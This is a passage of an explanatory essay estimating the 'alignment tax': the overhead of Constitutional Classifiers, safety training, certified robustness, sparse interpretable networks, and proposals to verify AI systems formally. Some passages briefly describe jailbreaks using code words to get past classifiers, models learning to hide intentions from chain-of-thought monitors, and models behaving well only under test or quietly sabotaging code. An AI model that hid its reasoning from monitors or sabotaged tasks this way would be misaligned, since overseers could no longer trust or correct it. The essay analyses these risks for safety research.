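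Like the bounds checks that Google added to its C++ code, classifiers take computing time on every run, so this overhead directly fits Leike's definition of a performance tax. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an overhead of 23.7%. The classifiers also raised the share of refused requests on Anthropic's Claude service by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal per 260 requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they reduced the share of test attacks that got past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. An earlier prototype had withstood over 3,000 hours of attacks by people, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its refusal rate and computing overhead as high.

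In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions. Leike, who defined the three taxes while at OpenAI, is a co-author. The overhead figures in the table are based on the assumption that the first version had the 23.7% overhead that Sharma measured.

| Version | Computing cost relative to the first | Implied overhead | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Requests refused per 100,000 |
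|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 23.7% | 18.7 | 73 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 35.6% | 8.9 | 38 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 6.6% | 8.8 | 36 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.1 | 50 |

The second version was safer because it checked each answer together with the question, which helped against attackers who had learned to use code words. An answer about "food flavorings" seems innocent on its own, but in the question the attacker had explained that the flavorings stand for chemical ingredients.

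The third version saved money by using a cheap classifier on everything and a better one only on suspicious conversations. If the cheap classifier costs one unit, the better one costs three, and 10% of conversations go on to the second stage, the average cost is

1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units

instead of three. In the last version, the first stage is a "probe", a simple formula that reads the numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4, which agrees with the table. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, since the classifier would cost about the same and the baseline would be lower.

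The tax therefore fell by a factor of almost 30 in about a year while the protection improved. But Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% depends on comparing 0.05% with the original 0.38%. In the later tests the first version refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the fall about 32%. The final version also refused more requests than the two before it. The figure of 5.1 weaknesses per million attacks comes from a single weakness in 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

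### The computing and labour that alignment takes

The best early figure for the development tax is from InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the computing cost of each stage in petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations per second for a day.) The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. Training it on examples written by people took another 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. The share is

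(4.9 + 60) ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

If Leike's guess of 5–20% for the whole alignment effort is right, most of the money went to researchers, human feedback and experiments, and only a small part went to the final training runs.

Such a share is harder to calculate for a current model, because developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning as well as alignment. Huang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's description of the last stage of R1's training, which was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Because the stage had both aims, nobody can say how much of it was an alignment cost.

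When safety training is a separate stage, the computing cost can be trivial. Training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight H200 processors, and training it on SafeChain took 15. If renting a processor costs $3 an hour, the bills are about $4 and $6. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. The bills exclude the cost of paying people to design the data and test the result. A single figure for the tax can also mislead, since DirectRefusal was cheaper to train with than SafeChain but lowered the model's reasoning score by 24 more points.

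Labour costs more. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. They estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417), or 2.6 person-years (1.8 to 4.1) at 1,800 working hours a year. Testing the final classifiers took another 1,736 hours, about one person-year. Building the system probably took much more. The later paper has 29 authors, and if they spent an average of three months each, that would be another seven person-years.

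Those sums resemble the 11.5 person-years that seL4's specifications and proofs took, but the baselines are very different. An unverified equivalent of seL4 would have taken four to six person-years. A frontier AI model costs so much to develop that ten person-years of safety work barely changes its multiplier.

The best-known figure for a company's whole safety effort is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give a new team working on the alignment of highly capable AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its total computing power would have fallen below 20% as the company added more. If the total had grown tenfold, the pledged amount would have been 2% of it. Other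 public figures for staff and budgets are hard to compare because companies define safety work differently. One might count a classifier engineer, a privacy lawyer and an alignment researcher, while another might count only one of the three.

### Waiting for release

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI spent about six months testing it and making it safer. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months previously.

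Documented delays are usually short too. On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests. The model had been due the following week and came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. A company has more reason to delay an open-weight model, because it can't recall the model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Constantin does not attribute this gap of up to 12 days to safety testing, so it would be wrong to count it as a tax.

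Testing can also delay a release by less time than the testing takes. Suppose a company needs four weeks to test a finished model, and three weeks to write its documentation and prepare its servers. If the teams work at the same time, testing delays the release by only one week. Anthropic tested its latest classifiers in a shadow deployment for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. The classifiers classified real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any, so customers could use the model throughout.

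All these periods are much shorter than the 18–30 months that a mid-level security certificate took in the GAO's study. One reason is that no outside body had to approve the models before release. Another is that competition makes each week of delay expensive. The figures therefore measure how long companies were willing to wait, and a thorough assessment might have taken longer.

### Certified robustness

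Few AI safeguards come with a proof, but one kind of proof, called certified robustness, resembles proofs about software. An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given image.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a version that works for large networks. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each one, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability *p*, no change smaller than the following radius can overturn it:

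radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot turn a 90% majority into a minority.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) improved the results by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the classifier was right on 88.6% of the images when no certificate was required. It was right on 71% with a certificate for changes up to a radius of 0.5, and on 54% with a certificate for changes up to 1.0. Later methods have certified somewhat more images, usually with even more computation.

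The performance tax is about 18 points for protection against changes of up to 0.5. These changes are tiny. A typical image for these networks has about 150,000 colour values, and if an attacker spread the change evenly, each value could move by only a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Turning the picture slightly or putting a sticker on the object would change the image far more, so the proof would not apply.

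The increase in computation is worse. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of an image to certify one answer, so a certified answer took about 100,000 times as much computation as an uncertified one. Even then, the certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because they estimated *p* from a sample.

Like a proof that a program does not crash, this proof needs no detailed specification. It only has to show that the answer does not change, a requirement that is easy to write down for any image. Correctness is harder to specify because nobody has a mathematical definition of a panda, so a certificate can guarantee that a network will keep giving the same wrong answer.

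### Networks built to be understood

The seL4 team designed its kernel from the start to be easier to verify. OpenAI has tried something similar with neural networks. In an ordinary network, each artificial neuron connects to thousands of others, and people can rarely tell what a particular connection is for. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small language models and, after each training step, kept only the strongest connections and set the strength, or weight, of the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

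They then looked for the smallest part of a model, called a circuit, that could do each of 20 simple programming tasks. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part copies that information to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

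Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Studying the circuit revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for, as verification did with TimSort.

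Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Explaining each circuit also took a researcher about a day, even though the tasks were chosen because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues think better software could considerably reduce the computation needed, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems.

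*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the remaining connections one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. The performance gap is still the main obstacle. As alternatives, OpenAI proposes studying sparse models as simplified versions of ordinary ones, or building a sparse counterpart for only one kind of behavior, such as deception.

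Reading a model's chain of thought is a much cheaper way to see what the model is doing, but it works only while the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. To keep it that way, developers may have to avoid training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, since the model can learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. OpenAI researchers have also found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation for each answer.

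### Safe answers from models that may not be aligned

Each of these figures measures the overhead of a particular safeguard. None of the safeguards establishes that a model is aligned, in Christiano's sense of trying to do what people want, so the figures do not add up to the alignment tax.

How safe s1.1-7B appeared depended heavily on the choice of test. After training on R1-ACT, it gave safe responses to 98.4% of the prompts in three safety tests. A researcher who used only those tests would have reported its alignment tax as that of a very safe model, but on a fourth test it gave harmful answers 40% of the time.

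Even a safe answer may not come from sound reasoning. Sun and colleagues used a test that grades answers and reasoning separately. One version of their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a single reward for safe responses, answered 98.8% of the prompts safely, but its reasoning passed in only 27.3% of cases. Their own method raised the pass rate for reasoning to 77.9%. So a developer could pay for safety training, see safe answers to nearly every prompt and still have a model that usually fails to recognise why a request is dangerous.

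*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* makes the general point that measured alignment is blind to whatever the evaluation cannot detect.

A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would still score highly, and any alignment tax calculated from that score would measure only what it took to pass the test.

Classifiers block dangerous answers without changing the model's goals, so they protect mainly against people who misuse it. They also cover only the subjects in their constitution, which in Anthropic's published tests were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 1% overhead is for guarding those subjects only, and a model that quietly sabotaged a programming task would not trigger the classifiers.

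Today's figures for partial safeguards are not necessarily a minimum for the tax of real alignment. The 2026 paper on scaling laws describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, and both the rewritten training data and the later classifiers gave similar or better protection with a much smaller tax. A method that did align a model might have a smaller tax than some of the safeguards it replaced, or it might have one as large as a sparse network's.

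## Whether the software ratios carry over to AI

None of the safeguards whose alignment tax has been measured makes a model aligned, so estimates of the full tax rely on analogy. The best-known one treats aligned AI as an engineering project and is based on how much longer such projects take when failure is unacceptable. Its accuracy depends on how closely AI resembles the software from which the multipliers of 2 to 25 were derived.

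### Yudkowsky's estimate

Yudkowsky made this argument in 2017 in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas. The article compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. A responsible project hurries where it can, but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. A reckless project cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky claims that the responsible project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

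The claim implies a delay of at least one year if the reckless project takes two years, and at least two years if it takes four. For a ten-year project the minimum is still two years, which is only 20%. The standard of success is also low, since the careful project could fail almost three times in four and still meet it. A project with better odds would presumably take longer.

Yudkowsky argues partly from experience in other fields. He thinks engineers usually need at least 50% more time when a system must meet strong demands for safety, avoid even one catastrophic failure, or work in conditions that nobody can test in advance. A space probe needs extra checking because nobody can repair it after launch. The makers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, kept it small and had to approve each element. An amateur can write an encryption system that seems secure with far less effort than cryptographers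 spend on one that is secure. Yudkowsky also cites NASA code that cost 100 times as much per line.

None of these examples has a measured schedule, and the factor of 100 does not seem to be measured either. There are also counterexamples, such as the Inmos processor, whose formal development finished at least three months before the conventional one.

The other part of the argument is about AI itself. People who do not fully understand a system cannot tell which part will fail, so they have to strengthen all of it. Yudkowsky's example is the Space Shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. He expects a careful AI project to build extra monitoring systems, keep opaque neural networks out of the parts it has to trust, and wait for people to approve major decisions. After a surprise, it would stop and look for the cause instead of trying patches until the system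 seemed to work. These reasons do not depend on the NASA figure, which makes them more convincing than the analogies, but they do not explain why the minimum should be 50% rather than 20% or 200%.

### Effort and calendar time

Yudkowsky's estimate is for serial time, the time from start to finish regardless of how many people are working. Most software figures measure effort instead. If a second team can do the assurance work while the first writes the program, a project might take twice the effort without taking any longer.

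COCOMO II has a formula for converting effort into calendar time. With average ratings, time grows roughly as

time ∝ effort^0.32

so doubling the effort adds only about 25% to the schedule. Applying the formula to some of the software multipliers gives the following results.

| Comparison | Effort multiplier | Time multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II, highest against lowest required reliability | 1.54 | 1.15 |
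| seL4 without tools, against a well-engineered kernel | 2.3–3.4 | 1.3–1.5 |
| seL4 with tools, against a well-engineered kernel | 3.8–5.7 | 1.5–1.7 |
| The Shuttle's reputed cost | 100 | 4.4 |

A schedule that is 50% longer corresponds to about 3.6 times the effort. By this conversion, seL4 supports Yudkowsky's figure if its total effort includes the work on its tools, and mostly falls short if it doesn't.

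The conversion assumes that managers can add people and divide the work among them, as they do on ordinary software projects. Research is harder to divide, and some of Yudkowsky's precautions cannot run in parallel. If an AI system has to wait a day for someone to approve each major step, hiring more programmers will not shorten the wait. The time multiplier for alignment could therefore be closer to the effort multiplier than the table suggests.

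### Specifying what an aligned system would do

The software ratios depend on several conditions that may not hold for AI. The most basic is that somebody can say what the system should do. The seL4 team wrote a specification of 4,900 lines, but nobody has written an equivalent one for alignment.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to tell what it believes. They could also use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm. That may work until a capable system optimises for the measure, when its advice can score well and still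 be harmful.

Without a specification, the software multipliers are too low. They may not apply at all, because extra proof work is useless when there is nothing to prove. But a specification doesn't always have to be complete. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can still require a self-driving car to keep a certain distance from people. Alignment training uses people's judgements of individual answers instead of a specification. Both approaches provide less assurance than seL4's proof, so even if either took little extra work, that would not show that full alignment would too.

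### Systems that nobody wrote

The seL4 team could choose a design that suited the proof, but a neural network's behavior depends on billions of numbers that training sets and no programmer chose. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The tools must also account for rounding in the computer's arithmetic, because a proof that ignored it would not apply to the real model.

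This raises the overhead of proof far above the software ratios. OpenAI's sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones, and they only make small models easier to understand, without proving anything about them.

One way around the difficulty is to verify something other than the network. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggests using neural networks to discover algorithms, then turning those algorithms into conventional programs that people can verify. Dalrymple and colleagues would check the network's proposed actions against a model of the world. Checking the actions could be easier than understanding the network, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

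Learning also reduces the effort that some alignment work takes. Training can change a model's behavior across many subjects at once, and for InstructGPT this took about 1.8% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Developers can't secure a kernel by training it on examples. The software ratios may therefore be too high as estimates of the effort needed to train a model to behave well, though they may be too low for the effort needed to prove that it always will.

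### How much of the work needs assurance

A simple formula shows how much a developer saves when only a small part of a system is critical. Let the unassured system cost 1, and suppose that a share *f* of the work needs assurance, which multiplies the cost of that share by *m*. The rest costs the same as before, so the total is

(1 − f) + f × m = 1 + f(m − 1)

and the tax is f(m − 1). It reaches 50% when

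f = 0.5 ÷ (m − 1)

With a multiplier of 10, this is 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 5.6% of the work.

| Multiplier *m* | Share *f* at which the tax is 50% | Tax if *f* is 1% | Tax if *f* is 10% | Tax if *f* is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 33% | 1.5% | 15% | 150% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 9% | 90% | 900% |
| 25 | 2.1% | 24% | 240% | 2,400% |

A multiplier of 2.5, near the lower end of the seL4 range, is enough to produce a development tax of 50% if a third of the work needs assurance. If all of the work needs it, the same multiplier gives a tax of 150%.

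For an AI system, *f* depends on what needs assurance. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, including $30 million for the software that controls access to it and isolates it from other computers. If only that software needs assurance, *f* is 3%, and a multiplier of 10 would add $270 million, a tax of 27%. If the model itself needs assurance, *f* is close to 1, because nobody knows how to separate the parameters that determine a model's goals from the rest. In that case, *m* would be the multiplier for assuring a trained network, which nobody has measured.

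Developers could also decide that only some of a model's actions need assurance. Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few dangerous subjects, which is one reason their overhead is so low. But someone has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Yudkowsky's O-ring argument implies that *f* will be large until people understand the system well enough to know which parts they can safely neglect.

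The formula treats *m* as fixed, but proof effort grows with roughly the square of a program's size. If *m* − 1 grows in proportion to *f*, the tax grows with the square of *f*. For example, a component that accounts for 5.6% of the work and has a multiplier of 10 adds a tax of 50%. If the component were twice as large, its multiplier would be 19 and the tax would be 200%. Keeping the critical part small therefore reduces the tax by more than the table suggests.

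### Finding and repairing failures

Verification revealed 144 bugs in seL4's C code, and programmers could fix each one directly. Failures in an AI model can be harder to find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

Repair may be even harder. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from July 2017, imagines a team that wants an alarm to sound when its AI reasons about a forbidden subject. The reasoning might be unreadable, be spread across many parts of the system, or change form faster than the team's tools can follow. Any of these problems could force months of redesign. The team might be tempted to keep retraining the system until the alarm stopped, but that might only teach the system to reason in ways the alarm misses.

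Both difficulties make the software ratios too low for AI, especially if the first serious failure would be irreversible and leave nobody able to learn from it. With most failures of today's models, however, companies can observe the failure, retrain the model and release a new version. A safety-training run can take only minutes.

For some uses, engineers can also design a system so that its failures are recoverable. Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, describes one way to do this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A capable AI controls a machine, with a simpler, trusted controller as backup. The system looks a few steps ahead and switches to the backup if the AI's plan would put the machine in a state from which the backup couldn't return it to safety. Engineers then need to prove that recovery remains possible, which is easier than proving that the AI always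 acts safely. The approach suits a power plant better than a research assistant, because no simple controller can undo bad advice that someone has already followed.

### When the method is unknown

The seL4 team built on decades of work on proof assistants and still spent nine person-years on tools. Researchers do not yet know which alignment methods will work for AI systems more capable than people. The software ratios leave out most of the work of finding such methods because they come mainly from projects that succeeded.

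Suppose each possible method takes ten person-years to try and has a 20% chance of working. The expected cost of finding one that works is

10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 person-years

although the successful attempt, taken alone, would appear to have cost ten. If researchers had to try the methods one after another, the search would also take five times as long on average as a single attempt.

Developers might have to pay for this search only once. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a tester has to repeat much of the work for every new model, whereas specifications and verification methods could serve many models. Suppose the research costs $500 million, each model costs $1 billion to develop, and checking each one costs $20 million. The tax is 52% if the developer builds one model and 7% if it spreads the research over ten.

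That saving depends on the methods continuing to work as models change. Leike expected more capable models to eventually need new methods, just as Rockwell Collins's proof techniques stopped working on more complicated instructions.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers think proof is worth pursuing for AI despite these problems. Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They reason that even an AI far cleverer than people cannot prove a false theorem, and that a reliable program that needs little computation can check any proof the AI writes. People could therefore use a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

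Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification, and secure hardware would run only programs that have such a proof. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that verifying seL4 took "gargantuan effort" and rely on AI to make such work routine. The AI-written proofs of 2026 have partly confirmed that expectation for ordinary software.

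If every maker of powerful chips had to follow the rule, no company could undercut its rivals by skipping the proof. But Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the verified programs will generally not be neural networks, so developers would still lose whatever neural networks do better than conventional programs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. If Hatfield-Dodds is right, the plan would turn much of the development tax into a performance tax.

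Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, would allow the AI to remain a neural network. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. An AI that manages an electricity grid illustrates how they would work together:

- The world model predicts how the grid would respond to a plan that the AI proposes.
- The safety specification sets out what must not happen, such as a power line carrying more than its limit.
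- The verifier proves that the plan meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds over *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of finishing without an error is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One remedy is to approve the AI for a short period and verify it again before each extension. This makes the guarantee more reliable, but part of the cost of verification continues for as long as people use the system.

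### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check the landing software for bugs but had not proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

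Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are too complicated to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Scientists also lack the measurements needed to start such a simulation. A years-long project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs long before it can help enough with modelling and measurement. Even with a valid proof about a DNA-synthesis machine, a buyer would need to inspect the machine closely to know that it matched the one in the proof.

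A commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a much stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Their examples include a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is much easier to specify than one that cannot make anything harmful.

Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. A model might give only an upper bound, such as 50 degrees for a temperature. If the bound always holds, engineers can rely on it without knowing the exact temperature. Similarly, scientists could check whether any of a virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell. If none would, they would know that the virus could not infect anyone, without having to simulate a whole body.

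Ammann acknowledges that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies. The cautious model is cheaper to build because it rules out some safe actions along with the dangerous ones. This turns part of the development tax into a performance tax, as happened when CompCert's developers left out optimisations they had not proved correct.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He estimates that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps anyone auditing the system, but it does not make the assumptions easier to test.

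Ammann also limits guaranteed safe AI to fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, which excludes chatbots. It is meant to contain a powerful AI and still get useful work from it, without changing the AI's goals. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work people could verify this way. The size of the tax depends heavily on the answer. If the fraction were 30%, a company that used its AI only for verifiable work would give up 70% of the potential value, even if the proofs were free.

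### Verifying the software around the model

A less ambitious approach is to verify only the conventional software around the model, such as operating systems, access controls and the programs that isolate computer tasks from one another. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in this direction with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to demonstrate that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

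In November 2025, the programme's leaders said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that they had abandoned the selection process for its machine-learning track and were widening the rest of the programme into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on these tools and on cybersecurity. The change shows where the programme expects mathematical assurance to have the greatest impact. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes it to rapid progress in frontier AI, so it is not an admission that proofs about AI systems are impossible.

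The software ratios carry over best to this kind of work. People write the programs, can often specify what they must do, and can keep the critical part fairly small. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates costs by assuming that seL4 took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines and that effort grows with the square of size. Firecracker, the program that separates customers' tasks on some of Amazon's cloud services, has about 50,000 lines. By this method it would take

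20 × (50,000 ÷ 10,000)² = 500 person-years

or 50 if AI made the work ten times faster. The xv6 proof suggests a lower figure. It took at most about half a person-year of human labour for 6,657 lines, which scales up to about 28 person-years for Firecracker. But the xv6 proof established less than seL4's, and both estimates extrapolate a long way from a single small kernel.

Verifying the software around an AI system makes the system easier to control but does not make it aligned. A proof might guarantee that a model cannot read files outside its own compartment, but the model could still sabotage the code it writes for its users. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified tools but does not consider them a substitute for work on the safety of capable AI. He also doubts that developers could avoid the problem by building tools instead of agents. Someone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly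 asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer.

### The case for a negative tax

All these positions assume that the alignment tax is positive overall. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment methods improve a system so much that even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt them. Its main example is training on human feedback, which made GPT-4 safer and more useful than the raw model. It also cites evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, and not just the final answer, improves safety and performance. More speculatively, it suggests that an AI built to take people's interests into account might work better with them.

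AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* later made a similar case to policymakers and investors, comparing alignment to the lightweight design of the F-16 fighter, which military leaders at first dismissed as naive. Verified software is a closer parallel, since some teams saved money by using formal methods to find faults early.

Several readers of the original post objected that the raw model is the wrong baseline. A developer could keep the helpfulness training and drop the refusals, and refusals may well impose a positive alignment tax compared with that model.

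Another objection is that the money has other uses. Suppose $10 million of alignment work raises a model's score on useful tasks by three points, while the same money spent directly on capability would raise it by five. The alignment work improves the model, but the developer still gives up two points. The post's reply is that some alignment methods might be the most cost-effective way to gain certain capabilities. That is possible, but showing it would require comparing each method with the best alternative use of the same money.

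One commenter also distinguished the effect of alignment work on today's products from the difficulty of building a safe, highly advanced AI. Alignment research could make every current model more useful while a safe superintelligence remained much harder to build than a dangerous one. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the two projects he compared even if the tax is negative for a chatbot, meaning that the chatbot is more useful than its raw model. His reckless project could use any alignment method that made its system more capable and skip the rest.
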